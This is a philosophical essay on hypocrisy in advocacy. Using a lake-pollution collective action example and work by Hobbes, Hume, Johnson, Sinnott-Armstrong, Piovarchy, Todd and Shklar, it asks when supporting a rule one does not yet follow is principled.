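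Such a reason also applies whether or not she has campaigned for anything. Pleasants, who is a vegetarian, thinks that eating meat is just as wrong for people who see nothing wrong with it, and he makes the same point about wealth. If egalitarianism is true, all the rich should give, including the many who have never argued for equality. Unlike them, the egalitarian can't plead ignorance, but she at least votes for the tax. She may well owe the poor more than she gives them, but to call her a hypocrite, a critic would need to find something else, such as a pretence of generosity or scorn for other rich people who keep their money for the same reasons she does.

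## The view that a rule for everyone need not bind its advocate alone

An advocate who declines to go first can argue that her position doesn't require it. The lake owner has said that the council should cap the waste of all ten factories, which doesn't entail that she should cut her own waste today. Similarly, some Swedes wanted their country to switch to driving on the right before it did so in September 1967, and driving on the left until then didn't make them insincere.

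To get from "everyone should be required to do X" to "I should do X now", we need a further premise, either about what doing X alone would achieve or about what the advocate owes other people whatever that would achieve. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) gives the example of a petrol tax. A person may think that the government should raise the tax to slow climate change without thinking that she should send it the extra money herself. Similarly, if the government neglects an unsafe bridge, citizens should press for repairs, but none of them has to go out and fill a crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everybody had filled one.

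Pogge (2007), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, defines a hypocrite as someone who publicly endorses a normative position as valid for all and deliberately violates it. Whether someone is a hypocrite then depends largely on which position they endorsed. Pogge imagines a judge who supports the ban on heroin because most people can't handle the drug and the law can't pick out the few who can. The judge thinks he is one of the few, and tries it. Pogge does not consider him a hypocrite, because the judge never held that breaking this law is always wrong, only that the state may punish people who break it. This reasoning seems right, but the judge has claimed an exemption that many heroin users would like to claim. The lake owner has a stronger case because she breaks no law and anyone can check her reason, that the other nine pipes are still running.

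### Whether a missing rule is a relevant difference

In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, Rossi relies on a principle called Normative Universality, which holds that if one agent ought or ought not to do something, the same is true of any other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. Rossi thinks anyone who understands words like "ought" accepts this principle at least implicitly, and compares it with Henry Sidgwick's remark that whoever judges an act right for himself implicitly judges it right for anyone like him in the respects that matter.

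Under this principle, the owner can't hold that she may pollute until there is a cap but the other nine may not, unless she can point to some difference between them and her. But the principle doesn't settle whether her situation now is relevantly similar to her situation under a cap. The absence of a law is unlikely to be a relevant difference by itself, since murder would be wrong without a law against it. If the cap matters, it must be because something else changes when it takes effect.

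Thomas Hobbes thought that a rule becomes safe to follow when others follow it too. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he lists the rules that reason gives to people who want peace, such as keeping agreements and claiming no more than an equal share. These rules always bind people *in foro interno*, in conscience, to want them to take effect, but don't always bind *in foro externo*, in action. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", which would defeat the rules' purpose of preserving people.

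Hobbes still requires such a person to keep up an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards the rules. Once he has sufficient security that others will follow them, he must follow them too, and if he doesn't, he is seeking war. When people settle the terms of peace, nobody may keep a right that he would refuse to the rest, so an owner could not demand a cap that exempted factories like hers. The excuse also applies only when following a rule that others ignore would ruin someone, so it doesn't cover an owner whose filters would cost her a tenth of one year's profit.

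David Hume made a related observation in 1740. When others break the rules of justice, he wrote, their example gives me a new reason to break them, because I would be "the cully of my integrity" (a cully is a dupe) if I alone held back. Hume was explaining why people break rules that serve them all, not quite excusing them. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project fails if he shirks, but a thousand can't, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the others. People remedy this by setting up magistrates who hold everyone to the rules. An advocate can therefore coherently want the state to compel her to do what she won't volunteer to do, which on Hume's account is roughly why people have governments.

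### The lake in numbers

Suppose each factory's waste does one unit of harm to each of the ten owners, including its own, and filters cost each factory the equivalent of 5 units. If all ten fit filters, each owner avoids 10 units of harm and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. An owner who fits them alone avoids only 1 unit and pays 5, so she loses 4, while the other nine each gain 1 without paying. This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

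Now suppose the other nine owners have already fitted theirs. The tenth can keep polluting and be 9 better off than she was at the start, or join them and be 5 better off. Joining last therefore costs her 4, the same as going first. If that cost is her only reason for refusing to go first, she has the same reason to refuse however many others have joined. The others' inaction doesn't raise her cost of joining, so if it excuses her, it must do so for some other reason.

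One possible reason is fairness. An owner who keeps polluting takes unfair advantage of the other nine if they have paid for clean water, but not if none of them has.

The other possibility is that her restraint achieves less while the others are free to pollute. Filters raise her prices, so some customers move to the factory across the bay, which then discharges more. *Displacement*, or *d*, is the share of the harm avoided by one party's restraint that others then cause instead. If she stops alone, the harm she prevents is 10(1 − *d*).

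If nobody takes her customers, *d* is 0 and she prevents 10 units of harm at a cost of 5. She is 4 worse off, but the ten owners together are 5 better off. So she can't argue that stopping alone would be pointless, only that it's unfair for her to pay for her rivals' clean water. That is a reasonable complaint against nine rich competitors but a much weaker one against children who swim there.

If *d* is 0.8, she pays 5 to prevent 2 units of harm, and the fish would probably gain more if she spent the money on the campaign. If *d* is 1.2, her orders have gone to an older plant that discharges more waste for the same output, and her sacrifice adds 2 units of harm, since 10(1 − 1.2) = −2. Someone who cared only about the fish would keep her pipe open and campaign for the cap.

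The lack of a rule is a relevant difference here. Under a cap on all ten factories, her customers couldn't move to a dirtier factory on the same lake, so displacement there would fall to zero and her restraint would do some good that it doesn't do now. But the difference is only as large as *d*, and every owner has an incentive to overestimate *d*. She should be able to say which rivals have spare capacity and why her customers would switch to them.

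### Campaigning instead of abstaining

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, develops this view through Garrett Hardin's parable of a shared pasture. If X animals graze there, a herder who adds one gets all the benefit and bears about 1/X of the damage, while a herder who removes one bears the whole loss and gets about 1/X of the benefit to the pasture. Other herders' animals eat the grass she saves, and over time the herders who limit their herds lose their living to those who don't. Johnson concludes that a herder has no duty to cut her herd alone, but does have a duty to work for an agreement that limits every herd and then to keep it, even when she could cheat unnoticed.

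He adds that restraint is a poor way of communicating. In Hardin's game, herders can signal to one another only by adding or removing animals, which is part of why it ends in disaster. Real herders can call a meeting, so one who responds to overgrazing by quietly selling her sheep is limiting herself to the signals available in the game.

Johnson assumes throughout that no single herder harms the pasture. That is how he distinguishes overgrazing from murder, where each act has its own victim. He finds another case harder, in which people throw pebbles onto a pile that will crush an innocent man, though no single pebble hurts him. Most of us would condemn the throwers. Johnson explains this mainly by saying that our shared moral beliefs already amount to a kind of collective agreement not to contribute to an innocent person's death, whereas we have no agreement yet about activities only recently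 found to be harmful. This explanation is unconvincing, because if people already agree that nobody should help to poison others, that agreement covers factory owners as soon as they learn what their waste does. Johnson also mentions that restraint may require sacrifice and may just hand the resource to somebody less scrupulous. These seem better reasons for treating the herder more gently than the pebble thrower.

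His argument therefore doesn't apply easily to every campaign. On the lake as described, each pipe does 10 units of harm by itself. Johnson also concedes that when one person cuts her carbon emissions, nobody else has an incentive to emit more in response. (In fact they have a small one, because her buying less fuel makes it very slightly cheaper for others, but their extra use will offset only part of her cut.) The argument applies better to fisheries and to firms whose competitors would take their customers. Johnson says we can't expect companies to take on costly protection alone when it may threaten their survival. He condemns only firms that actively oppose the agreements that would bind them all.

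Sinnott-Armstrong's argument relies less on displacement than on how little one person's emissions matter. One joyride in a gas-guzzling car is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, and he compares it to pouring a quart of water into a flood. In *It's Not My Fault*, he surveys the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none shows that individuals have an obligation to reduce their emissions. He thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working for a law against it. He allows that not driving might be morally better, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps be ashamed. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same position, but only for "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases.

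But a small effect is still an effect. Sinnott-Armstrong himself thinks that someone who fills a squirt gun by taking one drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst harms them, even though none of them will notice. Ten units of harm are still ten units when they are spread over ten million people. A joyride may do no damage at all, but the fact that it is one of billions doesn't show that. His answer to the charge of hypocrisy is stronger. Someone who claims a tax break she thinks shouldn't exist would not change the policy by refusing it, and claiming it doesn't make her vote against the policy any less sincere.

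In *Is It All For Nothing?*, Freiman (2023) applies the comparison with voting that he and Brennan used against rich egalitarians to climate change. He argues that if futility excuses the joyride, it also excuses not voting. He puts the chance of casting the decisive vote in an American presidential election at about one in 60 million, and voting well also takes hours of learning about carbon taxes and subsidies. Budolfson holds that nobody has to do what is both burdensome and futile, but he tries to keep a duty to support good policy. He imagines a stampede in which each runner holds a button. If more than half press, everyone stops safely, but a runner who stops alone will be trampled to death. The runners seem to have a duty to press but not to stop. Freiman answers that the example leaves out the odds. If a runner had to spend her whole Saturday pressing, with one chance in 60 million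 of making the difference, she might not have to press either.

Freiman is right that a defender can't count small chances when she votes and ignore them when she drives. Suppose a better climate policy would be worth 100 dollars to each of 330 million Americans. A one in 60 million chance of bringing it about is then worth about 550 dollars to the country, enough to justify an afternoon of reading before she votes. But the same method also lets us put a dollar value on the expected harm of a joyride.

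Displacement can make abstaining less effective than campaigning, for the reason Johnson gave. Other herders can use the grass that one herder saves, but they can't use up the benefit of her organising. Opponents may campaign back, but her speeches don't give them new business. The advocate's chance of changing the rule also matters. One of ten owners speaking to a small council has a far better chance than one voter in a national election, and a large company may have a better chance still. So the view best suits advocates who have real influence over the rule and strong competitors, and it suits the ordinary motorist rather badly.

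Johnson derives the duty to organise from a general duty to promote the common good, and describes it as what Kant called an imperfect duty, one that doesn't specify how much time or effort a person must give. An advocate who does little may therefore still claim to fulfil it. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson's analysis but thinks that the users of a commons have a further duty. Everyone must take reasonable precautions against harming others, and someone who would otherwise contribute to a harm that only arises in aggregate does so by trying to establish a collective solution. On this view, a factory owner has a reason to campaign that a birdwatcher on the shore doesn't share, because campaigning is part of the owner's responsibility for her own waste.

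### When non-compliance is principled

These arguments suggest four conditions for principled non-compliance. The advocate must be open about not following the rule, make a real effort to bring it about, be ready to comply once it binds others, and not blame other people for the same conduct.

Openness matters even for someone who blames nobody. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* describes a lecherous priest who never condemns the teenagers in his parish, but gently and compassionately advises them to resist sexual temptation while not resisting it himself. He is plainly a hypocrite despite his kindness. Real work is Hobbes's "endeavour", and it should bear some proportion to the advocate's influence and to the harm she is doing in the meantime. Readiness to follow the rule matters because, by the arithmetic of the lake example, she will be as tempted after the rule takes effect as she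 was before. She shows it by supporting inspections that would catch her and by asking for no exemption.

The ban on blame follows from Normative Universality. If she condemns the factory across the bay for discharging waste, she must accept that anyone in the same position acts wrongly, and she is in the same position. She can still condemn an owner who bribes the council to reject the cap, because she isn't doing that.

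An owner who meets all four conditions isn't a hypocrite, but she may still be wrong to keep polluting. For example, she would be wrong if *d* were 0 and her waste were making children ill. She would then be mistaken about what she owes the children, even though she has deceived nobody and asked for no privilege.

A rich supporter of higher taxes can meet the conditions too. The economist Kaushik Basu argues in Project Syndicate that a person can, without contradiction, be rich, refuse to give up her wealth unilaterally, and think the system that made her rich is unfair. He cites Paul Samuelson, who became wealthy from his economics textbook. Samuelson wrote that he felt no guilt when his income rose above the median, and that he had "generally voted against my own economic interests" on redistributive taxes. His openness is admirable, but if voting was all he did, it was little for one of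 the most influential economists of his century. A supporter like Samuelson would also have to pay the new tax without moving her money abroad, and she couldn't call her neighbours greedy for paying only what the present law requires, as many speeches about the rich do.

Her reason for not giving now is much weaker than the factory owner's. In *Russell Brand is Not a Hypocrite*, Studebaker defends the British comedian, who attacked inequality while worth an estimated $15 million. Studebaker calculates that Brand's fortune, divided among the 12.8 million people in Britain below the poverty line, would give each about $1.17, and adds that giving it to fewer of them would treat only the symptoms. Cohen's replies to those two defences also apply here.

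Studebaker also warns that the state and other rich people would do less if Brand gave more. The defence needs this kind of claim about displacement. But for *d* to reach even one half, every pound Brand gave would have to make others withhold fifty pence, and Studebaker gives no reason to expect so large an effect. In general, others do not offset a gift to a poor person by giving less, so *d* is low, and the rich supporter's position is much closer to that of the owner who could prevent 10 units of harm at a cost of 5.

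The economist Bryan Caplan challenges this view in a post on Econlib (2011) replying to Karl Smith. Smith thought most rich people who support higher taxes on the rich would like other rich people to pay more while they paid less. Since nobody will agree to that, they will settle for a tax on all the rich, themselves included, but won't agree to pay more alone. Caplan asks which moral theory could justify this. He says most duty-based theories don't make a duty to help the poor depend on enforcement, and if a tax does good by helping the poor, a voluntary gift should presumably do the same good.

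Caplan is right that enforcement by itself changes nothing. It matters when it changes what other people do, and therefore what one person's restraint achieves. The assumption he marks with "presumably" is correct where *d* is close to 0, as it is with most gifts, but not on the pasture. One of his readers added that if Smith needn't give 100 dollars now, he could hardly object morally to someone who later dodged a tax of 100 dollars, since the poor lose the same sum either way. Smith can reply that the dodger is unfairly enjoying a better society that others are paying for, whereas nobody is paying today, so Smith isn't free-riding on anyone.

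In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that people who fail to do their part can't increase what the rest of us must sacrifice. Each person must do her own fair share but needn't take up the slack. If everyone complied, the rich supporter would be poorer by the amount of the tax she proposes, so on Murphy's view she should be willing to lose about that much now, though she may refuse to pay for the others as well. The lake owner has a stronger case for waiting. Full compliance would leave her 5 better off than she is today, while stopping alone would leave her 4 worse off, so going first would require far more than her share.

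### If everyone makes the same plea

Critics will say that this would excuse everybody. Each of the ten owners can truthfully point to the other nine and promise to stop when they do, and the lake dies while they wait. Sinnott-Armstrong would not be troubled by the form of this objection. He notes that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a particular person may decide not to have any. He also thinks that in a noisy airport, where people are missing their flights because everyone is talking loudly, one more loud talker does nothing wrong if the others will carry on regardless. But each owner who carries on helps to make that condition true for the other nine.

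A better answer is that if all ten owners meet the conditions, they are all working openly for the cap and are ready to obey it, so the council will have little trouble passing one. When everyone points to others' inaction as an excuse and the rule still isn't passed, usually some of them are not working for it or are working against it, and they aren't entitled to the excuse. One example is an owner who tells reporters that she would gladly stop if the others did, then misses the meeting at which they might have agreed to stop.

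This answer works only where there is a council. Governments that want a global limit on emissions have no authority above them to pass one, and ten willing governments may each be afraid to move first. Johnson says that working for an agreement may itself involve unilateral action, since someone has to begin. An advocate in that position could offer to stop if a stated number of others do. She gives up nothing if they refuse, and has no excuse to continue if they accept. She could also take the easiest steps first. As Johnson points out, restraint is a better bet when it demands less, because she risks less and others are more likely to do what is easy. If filters cost 1 instead of 5, and *d* is 0, the owner would break even by fitting them even if no one else did, so the other nine pipes would not explain her failure to fit them.

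## The view that readiness to bear costs is what counts

An owner who won't go first can say that she would gladly fit filters once the cap binds all ten factories. If that is true, she is much less open to criticism. Otherwise, her openness and her arguments about displacement do little to defend her. Some philosophers think that people who call someone a hypocrite really want to know whether that person is ready to bear the costs of what she advocates. On their view, a mismatch between her words and her conduct matters only as evidence that she isn't sufficiently committed to the values she appeals to, and that evidence can mislead.

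### Commitment and the right to blame

In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd (2019) holds that a person has the standing to blame a wrongdoer if and only if she is committed to the values that condemn the wrong. Commitment requires at least endorsing the value as genuine and having some motivation to act on it. In his cases, people's commitments don't match their past conduct.

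At 25, a man leaves his wife and newborn child to travel the world and find himself. By 45 he has reconciled with them and become a devoted father, and he is indignant when he hears of a young man doing the same thing. Todd thinks he is entitled to be, though not in every tone of voice. He can't say that he fails to understand how anyone could do it, because he knows exactly how people talk themselves into it. (An anonymous referee proposed the case as an objection, so not everybody shares this reaction.)

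The next case concerns accomplices. G. A. Cohen had argued that people can lose standing by being involved in a wrong, as when a Nazi officer condemns a soldier for obeying the officer's own order. Todd compares two death camp commanders who each order a soldier to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. In both cases the soldier sounds it, and the guards catch and execute the prisoners. Steffen, an ordinary Nazi, plainly can't blame his soldier. Jonas, who secretly works to save prisoners, had to send somebody and chose the man he thought most likely to show mercy. He can blame his soldier for obeying the order, because he cares about the prisoners' lives and Steffen does not.

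In one example, three shopkeepers are furious at a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops. Sebastian keeps setting out to steal, but his car breaks down or the shop is closed. Samuel would like to steal but has no car and no suitable shops within walking distance. Todd thinks that none of them is entitled to be angry, since they differ only in luck. If so, a campaigner who has never broken the rule may have no more right to blame others than one who has.

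Fritz and Miller instead hold that people lose their standing to blame by blaming unequally. Suppose someone who always answers emails promptly scolds his colleague Ellie for slow replies but never scolds Suilin, who is just as slow. Fritz and Miller would say he has lost the right to blame either colleague. Todd replies that the scolder has the right to blame both but is using it unfairly, which seems closer to what Ellie would complain about.

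In *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, Rossi defines a hypocrite as someone who is disposed to tell others that she is committed to a norm, is responsible for failing to live up to it, and is unwilling, without good reason, to accept blame from others. To accept blame in this sense is to put up with it, so a preacher who privately agrees that he deserves blame but hides his conduct to avoid it does not accept it. Hans, a customs official in Nazi Germany, has a good reason for not accepting blame. He professes Nazi ideals in company while secretly granting visas to Jews, and he could not go on helping them if he admitted what he was doing.

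An owner who pollutes openly can meet Rossi's condition by letting her neighbours criticise her for it. But this takes little commitment, since she could accept their criticism at every meeting for twenty years and never fit a filter. The "some motivation" in Todd's definition is also easy to have, because nearly everyone would rather the fish lived. To judge campaigners, we need to know how much commitment is enough.

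### How much commitment is enough

In *Does being a 'bad feminist' make me a hypocrite?*, Piovarchy (2023) asks this question about politics. His title comes from the writer Roxane Gay, who called herself a bad feminist partly because she enjoys music she knows is terrible for women and sometimes plays dumb in front of tradesmen. He argues that a pronouncement is hypocritical when the speaker isn't sufficiently committed to the values behind it. How much commitment is enough depends on what the values require, what else was at stake, and whether the speaker had the capacity and opportunity to comply.

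A person can lapse and still be committed to some values, but not to others. Someone who once leaves the lights on can still be committed to protecting the climate, but someone who commits one murder isn't committed, at that moment, to the values that murder violates. Values also differ in whether a person committed to them can do harm to prevent more of it. Suppose a man takes a job that emits huge amounts of carbon dioxide, solely to rise to the top and cut the industry's emissions from within. If he has good reason to expect success, Piovarchy counts his emissions as a product of his commitment, not evidence against it. A man who hunts serial killers and delights in killing them may also reduce the number of murders, but he would be a hypocrite to preach respect for human life. The requirement of good reason matters because almost anyone in a dirty industry could claim to be reforming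 it from within.

If the man takes the high-emissions job because no other job will support his children, he shows a proper commitment to them. But this clears him only if he would take a cleaner job that paid enough. If he would have chosen the dirty job anyway for some trivial benefit, the lack of alternatives was only luck and doesn't clear him. In a harder case, the cleaner job would let him be a minimally decent parent and the dirty one a fantastic parent. Piovarchy thinks that even if he chooses wrongly, the choice needn't show a lack of commitment, because reasonable people could disagree about it.

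Sometimes complying is too hard. If the man could get the cleaner job only by finishing a difficult and expensive degree, and even then had only a slim chance of being hired, we can't reasonably expect him to try, and we learn little about his values when he doesn't.

### The cost test

These factors are hard to weigh in politics. If Gay shouldn't buy an album whose lyrics degrade women, it isn't clear whether she may buy a different album by the same singer, an album from the same record label, or a ticket to a festival where the singer will appear. Piovarchy suggests looking instead at the costs of the change a speaker calls for. The *cost test* is whether the speaker is disposed to bear relevantly similar costs herself, allowing for differences in circumstances that make it fairer to expect these costs of some people than of others.

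Someone who says that nobody should buy such albums, and then buys one without an excuse, fails the test. She may be able to keep buying them without failing if she says instead that the labels should stop releasing them, either because a wealthy label can bear the loss more easily than she can change her habits, or because it is fairer to expect sacrifices from those with the power to change things. An established singer might lose millions by changing his lyrics and hardly suffer, while a newcomer with dependants might lose his only chance of a career, so a critic who includes newcomers in her demand is asking for much more.

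Todd thought there might be no deeper explanation of why commitment matters, but Piovarchy offers one in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*. Most people are conditional co-operators, who will follow a norm that requires sacrifice if they believe that enough others will. They therefore need to know whom they can rely on, and they judge this partly by whom others blame and what they publicly support. People who signal a commitment they don't have make such signals less reliable for everyone. On the lake, nine owners deciding whether to back the cap need to know whether the tenth would obey it, and are less interested in whether she would have stopped alone.

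That also helps settle which cost she must be ready to bear. In the earlier arithmetic, each owner gains under the cap but loses if she stops alone. An owner who refuses to go first is refusing a net loss that her proposal would put on nobody, so her refusal is poor evidence about whether she would obey the cap. A rich supporter of higher taxes is different because, as Cohen pointed out, she would lose the same sum by giving the money away as by paying it in tax. If she gives nothing, we have some reason to doubt that she is as ready to pay as she says.

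The lake example also shows that the test can be too easy to pass. A perfectly selfish owner would welcome the cap, then switch off her filters at night once the other nine complied. She would show commitment better by keeping them running when no inspector is around, or by paying for a campaign whose benefits she could have enjoyed for free.

### Advising and demanding

This complaint doesn't apply to everything an inconsistent person says. An alcoholic is not a hypocrite if he describes the harm drink has done him or advises other people not to drink. On Piovarchy's view, he becomes a hypocrite when he demands that they stop, or blames them for failing to, because he is then holding them to a standard he isn't committed to himself.

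The lecherous priest who gently advises teenagers against sex seems to be a counterexample, since he is a hypocrite even though he only gives advice. But the teenagers will assume from his advice that he follows the rule himself, whereas the alcoholic has told his listeners that he drinks. So advice seems to avoid hypocrisy only when its recipients know how the adviser behaves.

It can be hard to tell advice from blame. Todd (2023), in *Let's See You Do Better*, repeats a story from the philosopher Neal Tognazzini, who told his partner that, according to Peter Singer, we should all give at least 10 percent of our salaries to charity. His partner asked whether Singer gives that much, which he does. According to Todd, the partner asked because "we should all give" sounds like blame for those who don't. A speaker can cancel that implication by adding that he doesn't give that much either and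 isn't blaming anyone. It would then be silly to object that he is in no position to say it.

A campaign for a law isn't clearly either reproach or advice. The owner can truthfully add that she pollutes too and blames nobody, but she is still asking the council to fine people who don't comply, which goes well beyond advice. Her disclaimer removes the reproach but doesn't change the cost to the others, so she should have to pass the cost test even if she never criticizes anyone.

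In the same paper Todd defends a stricter rule, that one may criticise someone by a standard only if one does better by it. If Dan mocks Lucy's drawing of a dragon, he must be able to draw a better one or take it back. Todd thinks this rule and his commitment account lead to the same verdicts in moral matters, provided a normal adult who is genuinely committed to a moral norm always complies with it. If Jane were fully committed to not lying to him, she wouldn't lie to him.

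Piovarchy rejects the stricter rule and treats a breach only as evidence of how committed someone is. He thinks a vegetarian who eats meat once may still be committed enough to criticise people who eat it regularly, though he admits that our intuitions about this are mixed. He suggests that commitment comes in degrees and that the legitimacy of blaming others rises with it along an S-shaped curve, with no sharp threshold. This seems the better view of rules like the cap, because how much good an owner does by closing her pipe depends on the other nine, whereas Jane can stop lying whatever anyone else does.

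### When the cause needs more than anyone should have to give

Piovarchy admits a difficulty for his account. All the sacrifices we can reasonably expect of people may together be too little to bring about the change they want. Suppose six owners have given the campaign as much time and money as anybody could fairly ask, and the cap will still fail unless somebody leaves her business for a year to negotiate with the other four. Each of the six says that someone must do more, but none of them will. They say it because they care about the lake, yet they are demanding a sacrifice from people in their own position that they refuse to make themselves, which looks like a clear case of hypocrisy.

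He answers by separating hypocritical acts from hypocritical persons. What the six owners say is somewhat hypocritical, but that doesn't make them hypocrites overall, since their general commitment isn't in doubt. He points out that it sounds odd to say "I was a feminist for two days last week" but not "I was a bad feminist for two days last week." Being a feminist is a fairly stable trait, while falling short of one's ideals can be brief. Someone who falls short often enough, or badly enough, and has no good excuse may still be a hypocritical person.

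This seems a fair judgement of the six, but it doesn't help them decide what to say at the next meeting. The distinction between informing and demanding would help more. Each of them can truthfully say that the cap will fail unless somebody gives up a year, and that she isn't willing to do it. She would be giving the others useful information without demanding anything of them, and it might prompt somebody to suggest that they take two months each.

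### Three owners

The tannery's owner admits that her pipe is the dirtiest on the lake. She has set aside money for filters, contributes to the monitoring station, and has asked the council to inspect without notice. She also refused a councillor's offer to exempt tanneries from the cap. She therefore passes the cost test, even though she pollutes every day.

The man who owns the bottling plant has a clean pipe because bottling produces hardly any waste. He calls the other owners poisoners and demands a cap on waste that would cost him nothing. Then the council proposes to limit how much water each factory may draw from the lake. The limit would protect the same fish and cost him about as much as filters would cost the others. He hires a lawyer to fight it. If he honestly thinks the limit would do the fish no good, he may still be committed to them. But if he objects only to the expense,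 he fails the test even though he already meets the cap he demands, and like Samuel he owes his clean record to his circumstances.

The woman who owns the paper mill is harder to judge. She pollutes, supports the cap, and would willingly pay 5 units for filters. Her mill makes a profit of 200 units a year, while the small dye works next door makes 6, so filters would take 2.5 percent of her profit and 83 percent of her neighbour's. If "similar costs" means similar sums, she is ready to bear them. If it means similar shares of profit, she would have to be ready to lose about 167 units, and she might well oppose a cap that cost her so much. Even equal shares wouldn't make the burdens equal, because the mill could survive a terrible year that might close the dye works.

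Piovarchy's allowance for circumstances works well when the cost falls on people who can easily afford it. A cleaner can call for a tax on large fortunes even though nobody will learn whether she would have paid it. But the allowance counts against the mill owner, who is asking a poorer man to risk more than she would. She could answer by supporting a grant or a later deadline for small factories and paying her share of the expense. If she refuses, her neighbours may reasonably wonder whether she likes the cap partly because they can't afford it.

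They shouldn't tell her to keep quiet, though. In *Easy for You to Say* (2022), Maggie O'Brien argues that the retort in her title challenges a speaker's standing by appealing to an unjustified norm, and that the person for whom something is easy to say is often the one who should say it. The mill owner probably has an evening to spare for the council, while the owner of the dye works may not.

A more basic objection to the cost test is that nobody can see a disposition. Any owner can say that she would comply, and some who say it are lying or have never thought about it. Piovarchy replies that we can gather evidence over time. Leaders often stay in their positions for years, and we can question friends and colleagues about their reasons, see which incentives they respond to, and compare them with others in similar circumstances.

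Elsewhere, in response to Jessica Isserow, Piovarchy considers judging people by the commitment they have shown, whatever they may secretly be like. Isserow discusses a German who moved to Argentina before the Second World War and would have become a Nazi if he had stayed. She thinks he is entitled to his outrage when he sees the Nazis on the news, because he has never shown any lack of commitment. Piovarchy says this depends on how quickly the man would have changed. If he would have joined the Nazis within a day of missing his passage, something is wrong with his outrage. If it would have taken years, his values would have changed along the way, and his outrage now is honest. But Piovarchy is also willing to judge people by the commitment they have shown, in which case an adulterer who sincerely repents overnight must still prove faithful for some time before he can blame other adulterers.

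Manifested commitment is easier to judge campaigners by, but many have never had to show any. Before the council proposed its limit on drawing water, the other owners couldn't have known whether the bottler would accept a cost for the sake of the fish. They would have had good reason not to rely on him yet, but too little evidence to call him a hypocrite.

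## The view that hypocrisy and lip service should often be tolerated

Suppose the bottler admits over a drink that the limit on drawing water would help the fish, and that he is fighting it only because of the cost. The other owners now have evidence against him, but the council votes on the waste cap next week, his speeches have persuaded half the town, and exposing him may also defeat the cap. Some writers would advise the owners not to call him a hypocrite. They think hypocrisy does less harm than people suppose, and that attacking it is often worse.

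La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French moralist, called hypocrisy the tribute that vice pays to virtue. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, take this to mean that a hypocrite at least says the right thing, which is better than both saying and doing the wrong thing. They give the example of liberal democracies that preach human rights and violate them. It would be best if these countries changed their conduct, but becoming consistent by giving up the preaching would be worse than remaining hypocritical.

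The maxim covers only people who pay lip service to something good. Rossi (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Political Hypocrisy*, imagines a secret racist who campaigns on an anti-racist platform to win minority votes, and prefers him to an open racist because the platform will help the people it is meant to help. But Rossi thinks most people find a politician who privately opposes racism and panders to racist voters more loathsome than an open racist, even though he would probably serve the racist cause less reliably. He thinks this is because voters want politicians' words to show what they really care about, and will give this up only in return for something good. So the case for tolerating the bottler depends on whether the cap is a good idea, which is what the town is arguing about.

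### Ranking hypocrisy among the vices

Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, thought that liberals should worry less about hypocrisy because there are worse things. In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), she ranks cruelty as the worst vice and defines it as deliberately hurting a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), which reuses parts of that essay, she warns that if hypocrisy were the worst vice, people could excuse anything, including cruelty, by saying they wanted to avoid hypocrisy. A torturer who was frank about his work would then be better than one who was ashamed of it.

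Shklar still puts hypocrisy high on her list of vices, because it makes cruelty easier. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas talked of converting the people they were slaughtering for gold. Wanting to think of themselves as Christians didn't restrain them. Montesquieu remarked ironically that they had to deny that their victims were human, because otherwise someone might suspect that the conquerors weren't Christian. Their tribute to virtue made things worse, because they changed their opinion of their victims instead of their conduct. A polluter who convinces herself that something else causes the swimmers' rashes is doing the same on a much smaller scale.

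Shklar also explains why people accuse one another of hypocrisy so often. *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (Nyhan, 2005) quotes passages in which she describes hawks and doves arguing about a war. They disagree so deeply about when war is justified that neither can persuade the other, so each attacks the other's sincerity. The dove says that the hawk cares only about his party's fortunes, and the hawk says that the dove is showing off. Contempt for hypocrisy is the one moral belief they still share. If she is right, frequent accusations of hypocrisy are a sign of how deeply two sides disagree rather than of how many hypocrites there are.

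David Runciman, a Cambridge political theorist, doubts that people can mind hypocrisy as little as Shklar wants. In *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), he says that nobody enjoys being played for a fool, and that hypocrisy is very easy to find. He instead distinguishes two kinds of hypocrisy, a distinction that the blog review *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman* traces to Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist. First-order hypocrisy is pretending to be more virtuous than one is, which Mandeville thought harmless and even useful. Second-order hypocrisy is believing one's own pretence, which is dangerous because a person who doesn't know she is pretending can't control how she does it.

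Rossi describes a politician of the second kind, who often declares that his country should never start a land war in Asia and that politicians should always stick to their principles. When his party starts such a war, he votes for it and sincerely explains that it is a police action. People who accuse others of hypocrisy can also deceive themselves about how consistent anyone can be. University of Reading's *Are you a climate change hypocrite?* (2021) makes this complaint about newspaper attacks on imperfect climate activists. By mocking the actor Emma Thompson, the Mail made her cause look less worthy without having to show any virtue of its own.

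Runciman's distinction helps more in choosing a leader than in choosing an ally. The self-aware bottler isn't fooling himself, but he also knows exactly when his interests conflict with those of the fish.

### Whether to make the accusation

O'Brien and Whelan's main claim is that even if hypocrisy in politics is bad, calling it out is worse. The accusation attacks a person's standing and encourages others to stop listening to her, whether or not she is right. For example, when an Oxford student on a scholarship endowed by Cecil Rhodes campaigned to remove a statue of Rhodes, some critics treated his scholarship as though it settled what should happen to the statue.

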